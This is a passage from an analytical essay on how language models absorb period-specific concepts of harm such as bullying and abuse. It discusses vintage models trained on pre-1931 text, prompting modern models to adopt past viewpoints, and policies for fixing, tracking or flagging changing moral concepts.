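The mix of dates differs from word to word, because the frequency of each word changes over time. If a developer collected equal amounts of text from today and from half a century ago, about six in every seven uses of "trauma" would be recent, because the word has become six times as frequent in books. A model will therefore tend to learn the recent meaning of a word that has become more common, even if its training data includes plenty of old text. In Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, the historian Benjamin Breen notes that ordinary models learn from Sanskrit commentaries and Victorian advertisements as well as Reddit posts.

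Suppose someone asks a model, "A pupil once humiliated a less popular classmate in front of the whole class. Was this bullying?" The table gives invented figures for the training text relevant to this question.

| Period of the text | Share of the text | How often writers say "yes" | Share after a mention of 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1999 | 20% | 10% | 78% |
| 2000–2014 | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| 2015 onward | 50% | 80% | 10% |

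If the model simply reproduces the mixture, its chance of answering "yes" is the average over the periods, weighted by their shares:

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.54

So it says "yes" 54% of the time, which matches the usage of none of the three periods.

Now suppose the question begins, "According to a school inspector in 1985". Compared with the newest text, phrases like this might be 20 times as common in the oldest text and twice as common in text from the middle period. To get the last column of the table, we multiply each share by these numbers and rescale the results to add up to 100%. The chance of a "yes" falls to about 20%. It stays above 10% because later writers also discuss 1985 and often describe it in their own terms.

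One model can therefore learn several periods' usage and switch between them. A date in the question can prompt the switch, but so can other details. If the question mentioned a group chat, the model would give more weight to recent text, because text from the 1980s doesn't mention group chats.

Real models appear to use such cues. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, and introduced each question with a description of its setting, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. When they shuffled the descriptions among the questions, GPT-5.4's score for writing passages that suited the setting fell from 68.0 to 54.3 out of 100. Its scores for filling in missing text and for knowledge and reasoning fell by six or seven points. Many descriptions also gave a nationality, a genre or an author's occupation, so the dates account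 for only part of the effect.

Post-training can override both the mixture and the cue. If, for example, present-day raters prefer the answer "yes" and training on their ratings multiplies the odds of "yes" by 20, the chance of that answer would rise from 54% to 96% for the undated question and from 20% to 84% for the question about 1985. In the 1985 case, the model would then attribute today's definition to the inspector. This assumes that the raters' preference carries over to questions about the past. A developer could instead reward answers that keep to the stated period, which would make the cue more effective.

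Qiu and colleagues warn that such ratings carry the moral blind spots of the people who give them. Written rules also reflect the period in which they were written. *Policy Maps* (2024), which presents a tool for guiding how models behave, includes a participant's definition of bullying as abusive content aimed at someone "with the goal of making them feel bad". This requires intent, but not repetition or unequal power. A labelling guide in *Double-Edged Sword or Sharp Tool?* (2026), a study of AI help with school writing, defines harm as physical or psychological damage and gives mocking someone in public as an example. A model trained to follow either definition would probably count the single humiliation in class.

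The way text is presented to a model can change what it labels harmful, even if the period its concept of harm comes from stays the same. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) found that models labelled more sentences harmful when they judged each one on its own than when the sentences appeared together in a long text. A developer who compared an old model's judgments of whole stories with a new model's judgments of single sentences could mistake this effect for a change in the concept of harm.

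### Models trained only on old text

In *The Moral Choice Machine* (2020), Patrick Schramowski and colleagues measured whether the embeddings of questions such as "Should I kill people?" were closer to those of "yes" answers or "no" answers. To compare moral associations over time, they also trained versions on books and news from different periods between 1510 and 2009.

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) further trained copies of Meta's Llama 3 on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. But Llama 3 had already learned from modern text, so even the thirteenth-century copies started from modern usage.

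A vintage language model avoids this problem because its developers train it from scratch on text written before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because works from 1930 had just entered the public domain in the United States. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens written between 1700 and 1913.

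The cutoff date marks the end of the period such a model covers, so it can mislead as a label. Most of TypewriterLM's text dates from 1800 to 1900, and its usage is probably closer to Victorian usage than to that of 1913. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) reports a more extreme case. Liu set out to train a classical Chinese model on books written before 1840, and used a program to date many of them by the first dynasty name in their opening lines. The program wrongly matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. Only about 1.5% of the collection came from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644, so the model learned mostly from text two centuries older than intended, with some twentieth-century material mixed in.

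Later text also leaks into the English models. An earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as the president in 1936, and the current one can give some details of the Second World War. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a periodical that the library dated by its first year of publication. Such leaks are fairly rare. When Luo and colleagues asked the conversational version of talkie about 1,025 events after its cutoff, its answers showed knowledge of at most 0.9% of them.

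However, these tests don't rule out leaks of later moral attitudes. A researcher can check whether a model knows about events after 1913, but has no such clear way to tell whether its idea of cruelty comes from a later decade. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that later social values may have leaked in and would be difficult to detect.

They were particularly concerned about post-training. A model that has only learned to predict text tends to continue a question instead of answering it, so developers usually train it further on example answers from people or from a more capable model. Examples from either source would bring in modern assumptions. Luo and colleagues argue that removing modern facts from the examples isn't enough, because modern habits remain in the word choice and emphasis. An answer about a harsh schoolmaster might mention no event after 1913 and still dwell on the boy's emotional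 wellbeing in a way few writers then would have.

They therefore built every example answer from a passage written before 1913. A program rejected any answer containing words that were not in the passage, apart from common function words such as "the". Some modern influence remained, because Anthropic's Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, which people then reviewed, and language models helped choose which examples to keep. The restriction seems to have reduced the quality of the model's answers only slightly. In a comparison of answers to 376 prompts, the better version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, whose developer had used answers written freely by modern models.

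Levine and colleagues started in a similar way, with examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But they then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the ones Claude preferred. Finally, they trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that this inevitably made talkie's behaviour less true to its period, and mention that one version answered in lists after the process, like a web article.

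The judge was rating how well talkie followed instructions, not its morals. But a modern judge may rate an answer as more helpful if it shows sympathy for a victim or hedges a harsh verdict. If so, the training would gradually move talkie's idea of harm towards today's. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happened, but one could compare talkie's answers before and after post-training.

Ranke-4B is a family of five language models from the University of Zurich. According to daily.dev, each has 4 billion parameters, and their training data ends in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. Asking all five the same question could show when an answer changed. SourcePulse's *history-llms* reports that the project aims to interfere as little as possible with the moral judgments the models absorb from their texts. *History LLMs*, by the developers Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, states that such models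 reproduce a period's beliefs and judgments more reliably than modern models given a historical role, but it gives no figures for judgments about harm.

### An old and a new model on twelve moral questions

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared the moral judgments of talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. Both models completed twelve sentences, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is", with a verdict and a reason. Talkie completed that one by calling spanking justifiable because it prevents the child from doing worse. The other subjects included the death penalty, contraception, interracial marriage and paid work for married women. The two models gave opposite verdicts on ten of the twelve.

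This doesn't mean that they would disagree about five-sixths of moral questions, because the researchers chose the twelve subjects for being long contested. Eight came from Gallup poll questions first asked between 1936 and 1969, and four from the General Social Survey, which has polled Americans since 1972. The researchers favoured General Social Survey questions on which public opinion had changed most. They left out questions of fact, and their method would also have missed most moral questions on which everyone agrees, since pollsters rarely ask them.

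The researchers' method also made the contrast sharper. They sampled each model 25 times per sentence and usually picked an answer on the side that model took most often. On spanking and euthanasia, the samples included answers on both sides. In 94 of its 300 initial answers, GPT-5.5 commented on the question instead of taking a side, so the researchers restricted it to two options. Wording also affected the answers. Talkie took "For a woman to end a pregnancy" to be about childbirth until the researchers added "deliberately".

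It is also uncertain how well talkie's answers represent opinion in 1930. On five of the eight Gallup questions, talkie took the same side as the majority in the oldest available poll. Coin tosses would do at least that well 36% of the time. Leaving out abortion, because the 1962 poll asked about specific circumstances, raises the match to five out of seven, which is still weak evidence. The polls were also taken years or decades after talkie's cutoff, so a mismatch could mean that opinion had changed.

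Some mismatch is likely even if talkie has learned its texts perfectly. Yakura and colleagues point out that literate and well-connected people wrote most of what survives in print. Headmasters and magistrates had far more chances to publish their views on caning than the boys they caned. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard's library collections. If the victims of a practice were more likely than others to call it cruel, a model trained on surviving print would have a narrower concept of cruelty than the population of its period.

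The comparison also tests moral approval more directly than it tests the concept of harm. A person can think spanking is justified and still think it harms the child, or disapprove of it without calling it abuse. The ten disagreements make it plausible that the two models also apply harm-related words to different cases, but none of the twelve sentences tests this.

The study's main purpose was to find out how people respond to such a model. Many people believe that their society has become less moral over time, although surveys going back decades suggest that it hasn't. The researchers randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict how it would complete four of the sentences. Before and after, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much people today and people 100 years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good.

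| Average rating | talkie (121 people) | GPT-5.5 (119 people) |
|---|---|---|
| People 100 years ago, before | 5.49 | 5.54 |
| People 100 years ago, after | 4.66 | 5.39 |
| People today minus people 100 years ago, before | −0.80 | −0.61 |
| People today minus people 100 years ago, after | 0.07 | −0.54 |

On average, talking with talkie removed participants' belief in moral decline, because they rated people in the past lower afterwards, while their ratings of people today hardly changed. The researchers measured this only minutes after the conversation, so the effect may not last. Participants also knew they were talking to a historical model, and they tended to ask it about race, homosexuality and women's rights, where they expected its answers to differ most from their own views.

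The effect doesn't depend on talkie describing 1930 accurately. A model that exaggerated the period's harshness might have lowered participants' opinion of it even more. The trial is therefore good evidence that the period a model learns from can influence its users, but it isn't evidence of what people in 1930 believed.

### Whether a modern model can take a past viewpoint

Vintage models are expensive to train and less capable than the best modern ones. It would be easier to ask a modern model to answer as someone in 1914 would have, and several studies have tested how well this works.

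In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) had GPT-4o continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A second model, trained to estimate when a text was written, placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century. Showing GPT-4o 20 examples from the period instead of one didn't help. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, worked much better. After about 2,000 examples, the smaller GPT-4o mini wrote continuations whose estimated dates closely matched those of real passages.

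Human readers were harder to fool. In another test, experts saw four answers to the same question and tried to pick the one from a period source. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. They chose a fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time and the two ordinary models' answers a combined 14%. Earlier, experts had judged whether single answers were plausible for 1914, with only moderate agreement. The researchers mention the difficulty of deciding "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" Anyone checking a model's 1914 concept of cruelty would have the same difficulty.

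In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told models to behave as if their knowledge ended at an earlier date. The instruction worked about 82.5% of the time on questions of fact and 70% of the time on words whose meaning had changed, such as "TikTok", which once only imitated the sound of a clock. It worked only 19.2% of the time when a later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model that knows nothing after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, but models often answered 2021, when the Games were held after the pandemic delayed them.

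The result for changed meanings is the most relevant to harm, but it probably overstates how well a model would do with a word like "bullying". Gao and colleagues counted an answer as a success if the instruction moved it closer to the older meaning, even if it didn't fully match that meaning. "TikTok" also has two separate meanings, whereas most concept creep has moved the boundary of a single meaning. A model could reproduce Olweus's 1978 definition correctly and still apply today's boundary to a borderline case.

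Indirect effects may be a problem for harm concepts too. Newer ideas about bullying were shaped partly by the internet and by decades of research on the effects of bullying, and a model told to forget these may still make the judgments that followed from them. Models that reason step by step before answering did better on the indirect questions, with success rates of 70% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1 and 48% to 53% for OpenAI's o3. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) improved results by prompting the model to recall relevant knowledge first, and the gains were again largest for indirect effects.

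The *Chronologic* results show how much modern models have improved since then. When models wrote freely, GPT-6 Astra scored 93.0 for filling in missing text and 96.1 for knowledge and reasoning, compared with 6.3 and 22.6 for the conversational version of talkie. For writing a passage that suited its setting, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra scored just under 72 and talkie scored 32.9, on a scale where real passages from the period average 90.

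Underwood and colleagues also compared the probabilities each model assigned to real passages from the period and to false or anachronistic alternatives. They could do this only with models whose internal numbers are public, and the version of talkie without conversational training did best. This may be the more useful test for studying a concept, because estimating how many headmasters of 1900 would have called a caning cruel requires accurate probabilities, while writing one convincing answer as a headmaster requires only something such a person could have said. None of the models was accurate enough to provide a firm basis for such an estimate.

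The best modern models can usually match the style of a given decade, but they exaggerate how much the past differed from the present. Their nineteenth-century characters say "thee" and "thou" too often, and the women can be excessively pious. A modern model asked what people in 1900 thought of caning might likewise leave out those who already considered it cruel. Its 1900 concept of harm would then be too narrow, and concept creep since then would look larger than it was.

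### A test with matched models

No published study seems to have given vintage and modern models a set of borderline cases like those in McGrath and Haslam's questionnaire, the Harm Concept Breadth Scale. Talkie's developers have made such a study fairly easy by releasing a second model on their page, talkie-lm, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It has the same design and used the same amount of computation in training, but it was trained on modern web text. Comparing these two models would avoid most of the differences in size and design between talkie and GPT-5.5.

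Researchers would first need to adapt the stories. For example, a scene in which a woman clutches her purse in a shopping mall could be moved to a street, so that it makes sense in 1930. Each story should also appear in both an old and a modern style, because a model's accuracy can depend on style. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a modern test of common sense in older prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the accuracy of GPT-2 XL, a modern model, fell from 48.2% to 41.2%.

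The choice of words matters even more. In 1930 "trauma" still usually meant a bodily wound, so talkie might not classify moving house as a trauma for a boy simply because he had no injury. That would reflect the word's older meaning, not a narrower idea of psychological harm. Researchers should add words that were familiar in both periods, such as "cruel" and "bullying". They should also include obvious cases and non-cases, and drop any word for which either model fails to distinguish the two.

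Neither model has had conversational training, so it would be better to measure probabilities than to ask for ratings. After each story, researchers could compare how likely the model considers two endings:

score = log P("This was bullying") − log P("This was not bullying")

A positive score means that the model favours the first ending. One model might favour positive endings in general, so the researchers should also use McGrath and Haslam's harmless borderline cases, such as whether chess is a sport, and subtract any difference on those:

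breadth gap = (web score − talkie score on harm stories) − (web score − talkie score on harmless cases)

Suppose the web model scores 1.2 higher than talkie on the harm stories and 0.4 higher on the harmless cases, giving a breadth gap of 0.8. With natural logarithms, the web model's odds of calling a borderline case harmful are about 2.2 times talkie's, after accounting for any general difference in their tendency to answer yes. Writing each story at several levels of severity would also show how severe a case must be before each model calls it harmful. This would test for vertical creep more directly than the emotional intensity of neighbouring words does.

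Researchers could use the same stories to test how post-training and dated cues affect a model's concepts. If the conversational version of talkie has broader concepts than the original, the modern judge may have broadened them, although the etiquette manuals could also have contributed. If the web model's concepts become narrower when a story begins "In 1925", but remain broader than talkie's, the date recovers only part of the older usage.

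If one model's concept of harm were broader than the other's, the difference could come from the genre of the training text as well as its date. Web pages include forums and health advice, where people describe their own distress, while talkie's sources include patents and court decisions. A third model trained on modern books, newspapers, patents and court decisions would help separate the effects of genre and date.

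The comparison would also span about 90 years, so it couldn't show whether the concepts widened after 1970, as Haslam claims, or before. Copyright makes it hard to train and share models with cutoffs in the 1970s or 1980s. However, Luo and colleagues mention that economists have built families of models for financial forecasting, with a separate cutoff for every year from 2000 to 2024. Researchers could give these models the bullying stories and see whether later ones count more single incidents as bullying. If each model also learned from all the earlier text, the models would change less from year to year than people's writing did.

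## Whether a learned concept of harm should stay fixed or follow usage

Developers who train an AI system to recognise harm have to decide whether its concept should change when people's judgments do. The argument that drift makes alignment harder runs as follows:

1. A model trained on human text or judgments learns to apply words such as "abuse" roughly as the people behind its training data applied them.
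2. People in different periods apply these words to different cases.
3. A record of how people applied a word doesn't show which period applied it correctly.
4. So a model can learn usage perfectly, and its developers will still have to choose whose usage it should follow.

This is different from the claim that human values are too subtle for a model to learn. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) used four base models, which have had no post-training, to label claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice" as true or false. The procedure used no human labels and searched for a set of labels that fit together. The resulting labels matched those in a collection of crowdsourced moral judgments at least 81% of the time. But the judgments treated as correct came from people in recent years. A model that scored 100% would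 have learned those people's morality, but its score wouldn't show that their morality was better than that of 1975 or 2050.

People who see the wider concepts as corrections would deny premise 3. Text records people's reasons as well as their verdicts, and a model trained on the marital rape judgments could learn why the courts abandoned Hale's rule. Critics of inflation could also deny premise 3, because text records who stood to gain from a wider definition. The prevalence account casts doubt on premise 2, because if people call an act abuse when it is worse than most of what they have recently seen, their standard may have stayed the same while the cases changed.

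These objections weaken the argument without defeating it. Reasons conflict, and the tests for telling correction from inflation give no clear answer for many milder cases. A model that learned the comparative standard would still need a way to determine whether to compare an act with those of a violent decade or a peaceful one. A related problem arises for moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks. If realism is correct, developers have to estimate the moral facts instead of choosing values, but *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that realism supplies no method for getting from people's behaviour to those facts.

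### Whether agreement on grave harms is enough

Which period's concept of harm a model uses may not matter much if the aim is to prevent catastrophe. People in 1800 counted murder and torture as grave harms, as people do now, and most concept creep since 1970 concerns much milder acts. A model using either period's concept would presumably classify killing everyone as a grave harm.

The ProgressGym models, versions of Llama 3 each trained further on one century's text, offer some support for this. Qiu and colleagues found that the models' answers about basic moral concerns stayed similar from the thirteenth century to the twenty-first, while their worldviews drifted apart. However, the similarity could come from the modern text Llama 3 had already been trained on, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited success reproducing historical values.

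Slavery is a harder test. In 1829 the Supreme Court of North Carolina heard the case of John Mann, who had hired an enslaved woman named Lydia and shot and wounded her when she ran from a punishment. A jury had convicted him of battery. Judge Thomas Ruffin overturned the conviction, holding that a master's power over a slave had to be absolute. He admitted that this was harsh, so he evidently understood that the shooting had harmed Lydia. He had to decide whether the law of battery protected her from the man who controlled her.

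The dispute was about whose injuries count, as with the slave's eye in Hammurabi's laws. A model with Ruffin's concept of battery might have refused to help attack a free citizen but agreed to help run a plantation. By 1860 nearly four million people were enslaved in the United States, a catastrophe that many people in power at the time didn't treat as one.

Agreement on grave harms may be enough to rule out human extinction, which would kill the people whom every period protected. It is not enough if the concept of harm doesn't cover the victims. The philosopher Evan Williams argued in 2015 that our society is probably committing some serious wrong without knowing it, since almost every earlier society did. The treatment of farmed animals is one candidate. Vertical creep matters less here. It is important to a school whether a single shove counts as bullying, but neither answer would lead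 to a catastrophe.

### Four policies and one borderline case

Suppose a mother is angry that her ten-year-old son lied about his homework, and she doesn't speak to him for three days, though she still cooks his meals and drives him to school. The boy tells a school counsellor, who asks an AI system whether to record this as emotional abuse. The mother's silence would not have counted as abuse in the classic studies, but it might under the wider definitions of the 1990s. Suppose also that most counsellors today would say it should be recorded as emotional abuse.

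One policy is to fix today's concept. The model would then tell the counsellor to record the silence as abuse, both now and in 2046. This makes the standard predictable. Parents can learn it in advance, auditors can test for it, and nobody can shift it by changing how people talk. But any mistakes in today's concept would last as long as the model did. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) objects that a fixed choice "freezes a contingent moral snapshot as if it were universal". For example, a model fixed to the concept of rape in 1970 law would still exclude rape by a husband.

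Developers could instead retrain the model regularly so that it tracks current usage. If most counsellors in 2046 thought that three days of silence was unkind but ordinary parenting, the model's answer would be no. The strongest argument for tracking is that a community should be able to change its mind without its software holding it back. The main objection is that usage can change for bad reasons as well as good ones, and the model would follow either way.

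Some changes in people's answers may not reflect a change of mind. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in at least three sessions over up to two weeks. When the same pair of patients came up again, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved several trade-offs. Models trained to predict the answers had error rates 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent people than for the most consistent, depending on the model. Some people came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

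Raters' standards might also shift because of what they see. The prevalence experiments suggest that if a filter removes the worst messages before they reach human raters, raters who get no feedback may begin to mark milder messages as harmful. A model that tracked their ratings would learn this shift as if it were a change in values.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, proposed that a future superintelligent AI should aim for "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The AI would act on these wishes where they converge. This target depends on neither current nor future usage. In the counsellor's case, the AI would try to work out what people would conclude about the mother's silence if they knew how it affects children years later and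 had thought carefully about what parents owe them.

This policy is attractive because it allows for moral growth without treating every change as growth. In principle, it could have condemned slavery in 1829. But nobody can observe what people would conclude on ideal reflection, and people might disagree even if they knew all the facts. *The Specification Trap* considers a similar proposal, to give a system a procedure for constructing values instead of the values themselves, and objects that the system would still interpret values through concepts from its training. A model trained in 2026 would probably predict that ideal reflection leads to something like the opinions of 2026.

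*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) discusses a more modest proposal by Gabriel and Keeling to align AI with principles that come from a fair process. Real people could carry out such a process, but its result would still reflect the period when they did it.

The remaining policy is to represent several periods' concepts and flag where they differ. The counsellor would learn from the model that the silence would not have counted as abuse in the classic studies, that many people would now call it abuse, and that the difference depends on whether withholding affection can be abuse. The counsellor would still make the decision. But the school's form may have only yes and no boxes, and many automated systems have nobody to read an explanation. Presenting several views can also mislead people when one view was simply wrong. For example, a woman who asks whether her husband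 raped her should not receive Hale's opinion as an alternative.

Flagging seems best for a case like the mother's silence, where the disagreement is about degree and a person can make the decision. An automated system needs a default, and today's concept with a scheduled review is probably the most defensible one. It prevents the concept from drifting unnoticed and gives people a regular chance to correct it. The reviewers would have to ask something like Yudkowsky's question, but they could answer it themselves instead of relying on a machine.

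### Attempts to follow moral change

ProgressGym turns the problem of following moral change into tasks that a computer can score. It has texts from 1221 to 2022 and 18 historical models, a smaller and a larger one for each century, which stand in for the people of their time. An AI system learns from the answers of one century's model, then moves on to the next. To compare values, Qiu and colleagues condensed the answers to 5,104 questions into 19 scores, covering matters such as deception, loyalty to one's group and views about the origin of the universe.

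In the first of three tasks, PG-Follow, the system has to match the values of the current century. PG-Predict gives it extra credit if its values resemble those of later centuries. PG-Coevolve also trains the simulated people on the system's answers and then measures how close their values come to those of later centuries.

Qiu and colleagues compared a method that trains a model on each century's preferences in turn with methods that predict future preferences from past trends and train the model on those. The table shows the results for direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In these runs, each century's training built on the previous century's. Higher scores are better, but scores are comparable only within a column.

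| Training target | PG-Follow | PG-Predict | PG-Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current century's preferences | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Forecast one century ahead | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Forecast two centuries ahead | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

Forecasting did slightly worse on the prediction task, where one would most expect it to help. The longer forecast did best only when the system could influence the simulated people. Results were more erratic with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate model to score answers. With that technique, forecasting two centuries ahead and starting afresh each time gave the best prediction score (29.49), but both forecasting methods damaged the model so badly in PG-Coevolve that it could not complete the task. Qiu and colleagues describe all these results as exploratory.

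The larger problem is that the scoring treats later values as better. Qiu and colleagues say they assume nothing about the direction of moral progress, but two of the three tasks give more credit for resembling later centuries. A system that anticipated an inflated concept would score as well as one that anticipated a correction. Century-long steps are also too coarse to show most of the changes since 1970. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how extending a trend could produce a new concept. Someone extrapolating from opinion in 1965 might have predicted more concern for women at work, but probably not the concept of sexual harassment.

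### How models may change the usage they learn from

A widely consulted model can influence the usage its developers want it to follow. If it advises thousands of schools to record a parent's silence as abuse, the schools' records will become evidence that people use the word that way. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* calls this kind of effect performative target shift.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how a language model can settle on one of a word's several legitimate readings, bypassing the debate through which people would normally work out its meaning. "Harmful", for example, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and each has borderline cases. In one of the paper's examples, a judge in Washington, D.C., asked a language model whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day.

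People and institutions also settle the meanings of contested words. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think language models differ because so many people ask the same systems, tend to treat the reply as final, and can't appeal it as they could a court's ruling. If researchers use a model to label posts as toxic, its reading of "toxic" can be treated as the correct answer in a dataset others rely on. Other readings may gradually disappear, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call interpretive lock-in.

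The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often any of this happens. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports a related finding that in three families of models, including the GPT models from GPT-2 to GPT-5, the values of later generations clustered more tightly than those of earlier ones. This suggests that models may offer less variety over time, but not that their users' concepts are converging.

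Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, looked for effects on users. They began with a mathematical model in which people estimate some unknown quantity and consult one AI adviser. Each person makes observations, tells the adviser their opinion, and hears back a summary of everyone's opinions. They treat the summary as independent evidence even though it includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. The outcome depends on this product:

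(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, repeated opinions gain weight faster than new evidence accumulates, and the group becomes confident of something false. Here N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is how much the adviser trusts each person, and λ₂ is how much each person trusts the adviser. With 100 people, both levels of trust need only be slightly above 0.1, where 1 means trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own. Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a summary less as the group gets larger, so having many users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

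They also ran a simulation in which a small language model played 100 people with opinions on four contested questions from Reddit. These simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority that summarised the group's views. Their opinions on all four questions converged near one end of the scale.

The evidence from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, using 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active users, all six estimates of the effect of new versions on variety were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

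People may have used the new versions for different tasks. The measure is also weak evidence of what people think a word covers, because users could mention a narrower range of ideas and still disagree about whether silence is abuse. The mathematical model also fits harm poorly, since it assumes that people keep observing a fixed truth. If anything, that mismatch makes lock-in more of a concern for harm concepts, because people get little feedback on whether they have drawn the boundary in the right place.

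A model might also slow down changes in values without leading people to agree. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, describe a mathematical model of people with personal AI assistants. Each assistant has a picture of its user's values, based on the past, and its influence pulls the user back towards that picture. Meanwhile social conditions change, and so do the values that suit them best. If conditions change at a steady rate, the user's values eventually trail behind by

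lag = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

where v is how fast the best-suited values change, w is how quickly the user adapts, α is the strength of the assistant's pull, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user. With the default values from the researchers' simulations (v = 0.002, w = 0.05, and α and λ both 0.1), the lag is 0.08, twice what it would be without the assistant. The more slowly the assistant updates, the longer the lag, and if it never updated, the lag would keep growing. Fixing today's concept permanently would have this effect.

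If institutions base their norms on public opinion, the assistants slow the institutions as well, which Tomašev and colleagues call double stagnation. They suggest weakening an assistant's influence whenever its user's values fall behind new conditions. But this requires knowing which values suit those conditions, and people in disputes about concept creep disagree about exactly that. If a new usage is inflated, an assistant that slows its spread may benefit its users. These results also follow from the model's assumptions and don't show how strongly real assistants influence anyone.

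### What published rules say about harm and revision

Anthropic's rules for its Claude models show how one developer handles these problems. The 2023 version drew on sources as different as the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes the 84-page constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. During training, Claude uses the constitution's principles to criticise and revise its own answers. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company said it wants models to apply broad principles with judgment rather than follow specific rules mechanically.

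The constitution doesn't define harm precisely enough to settle the case of the mother's silence. It lists factors for Claude to weigh, such as how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they consented. It generally uses ethical words in their ordinary senses. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) says that a ban on harming humans would be almost impossible to program in the traditional way, because "harm" is ill-defined. A language model can apply the word without a definition, but its sense of the word comes largely from its training data. In practice, each model's concept of harm stays mostly fixed after release, and the next model's can follow newer usage.

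Broad wording also leaves room for disagreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment by He and colleagues in which several models applied Anthropic's constitutional rules to the same scenarios. In 85% of the scenarios, the models disagreed about what counted as humanity's benefit. He and colleagues would refine the rules, or restrict how models interpret them, until the verdicts match. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think that much of the disagreement is reasonable and that people should be able to see it. They describe an online content moderation system that applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each case. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy.

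Anthropic plans to revise its rules. The Decoder reports that the company calls its constitution a "living document" and sought comments from experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology, and from earlier Claude models. Consulting earlier models may create a small feedback loop, because the usage they learned can influence the rules for later models. OpenAI publishes dated versions of its rules, the Model Spec, so readers can compare them.

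Comparing texts won't reveal every change, however. If the word "harmful" stays in the rules but the next model learns from newer data, its verdicts can shift even though the wording hasn't. Developers could reveal these shifts by testing each new model on the same borderline cases, including some like the mother's three days of silence, and publishing the answers.
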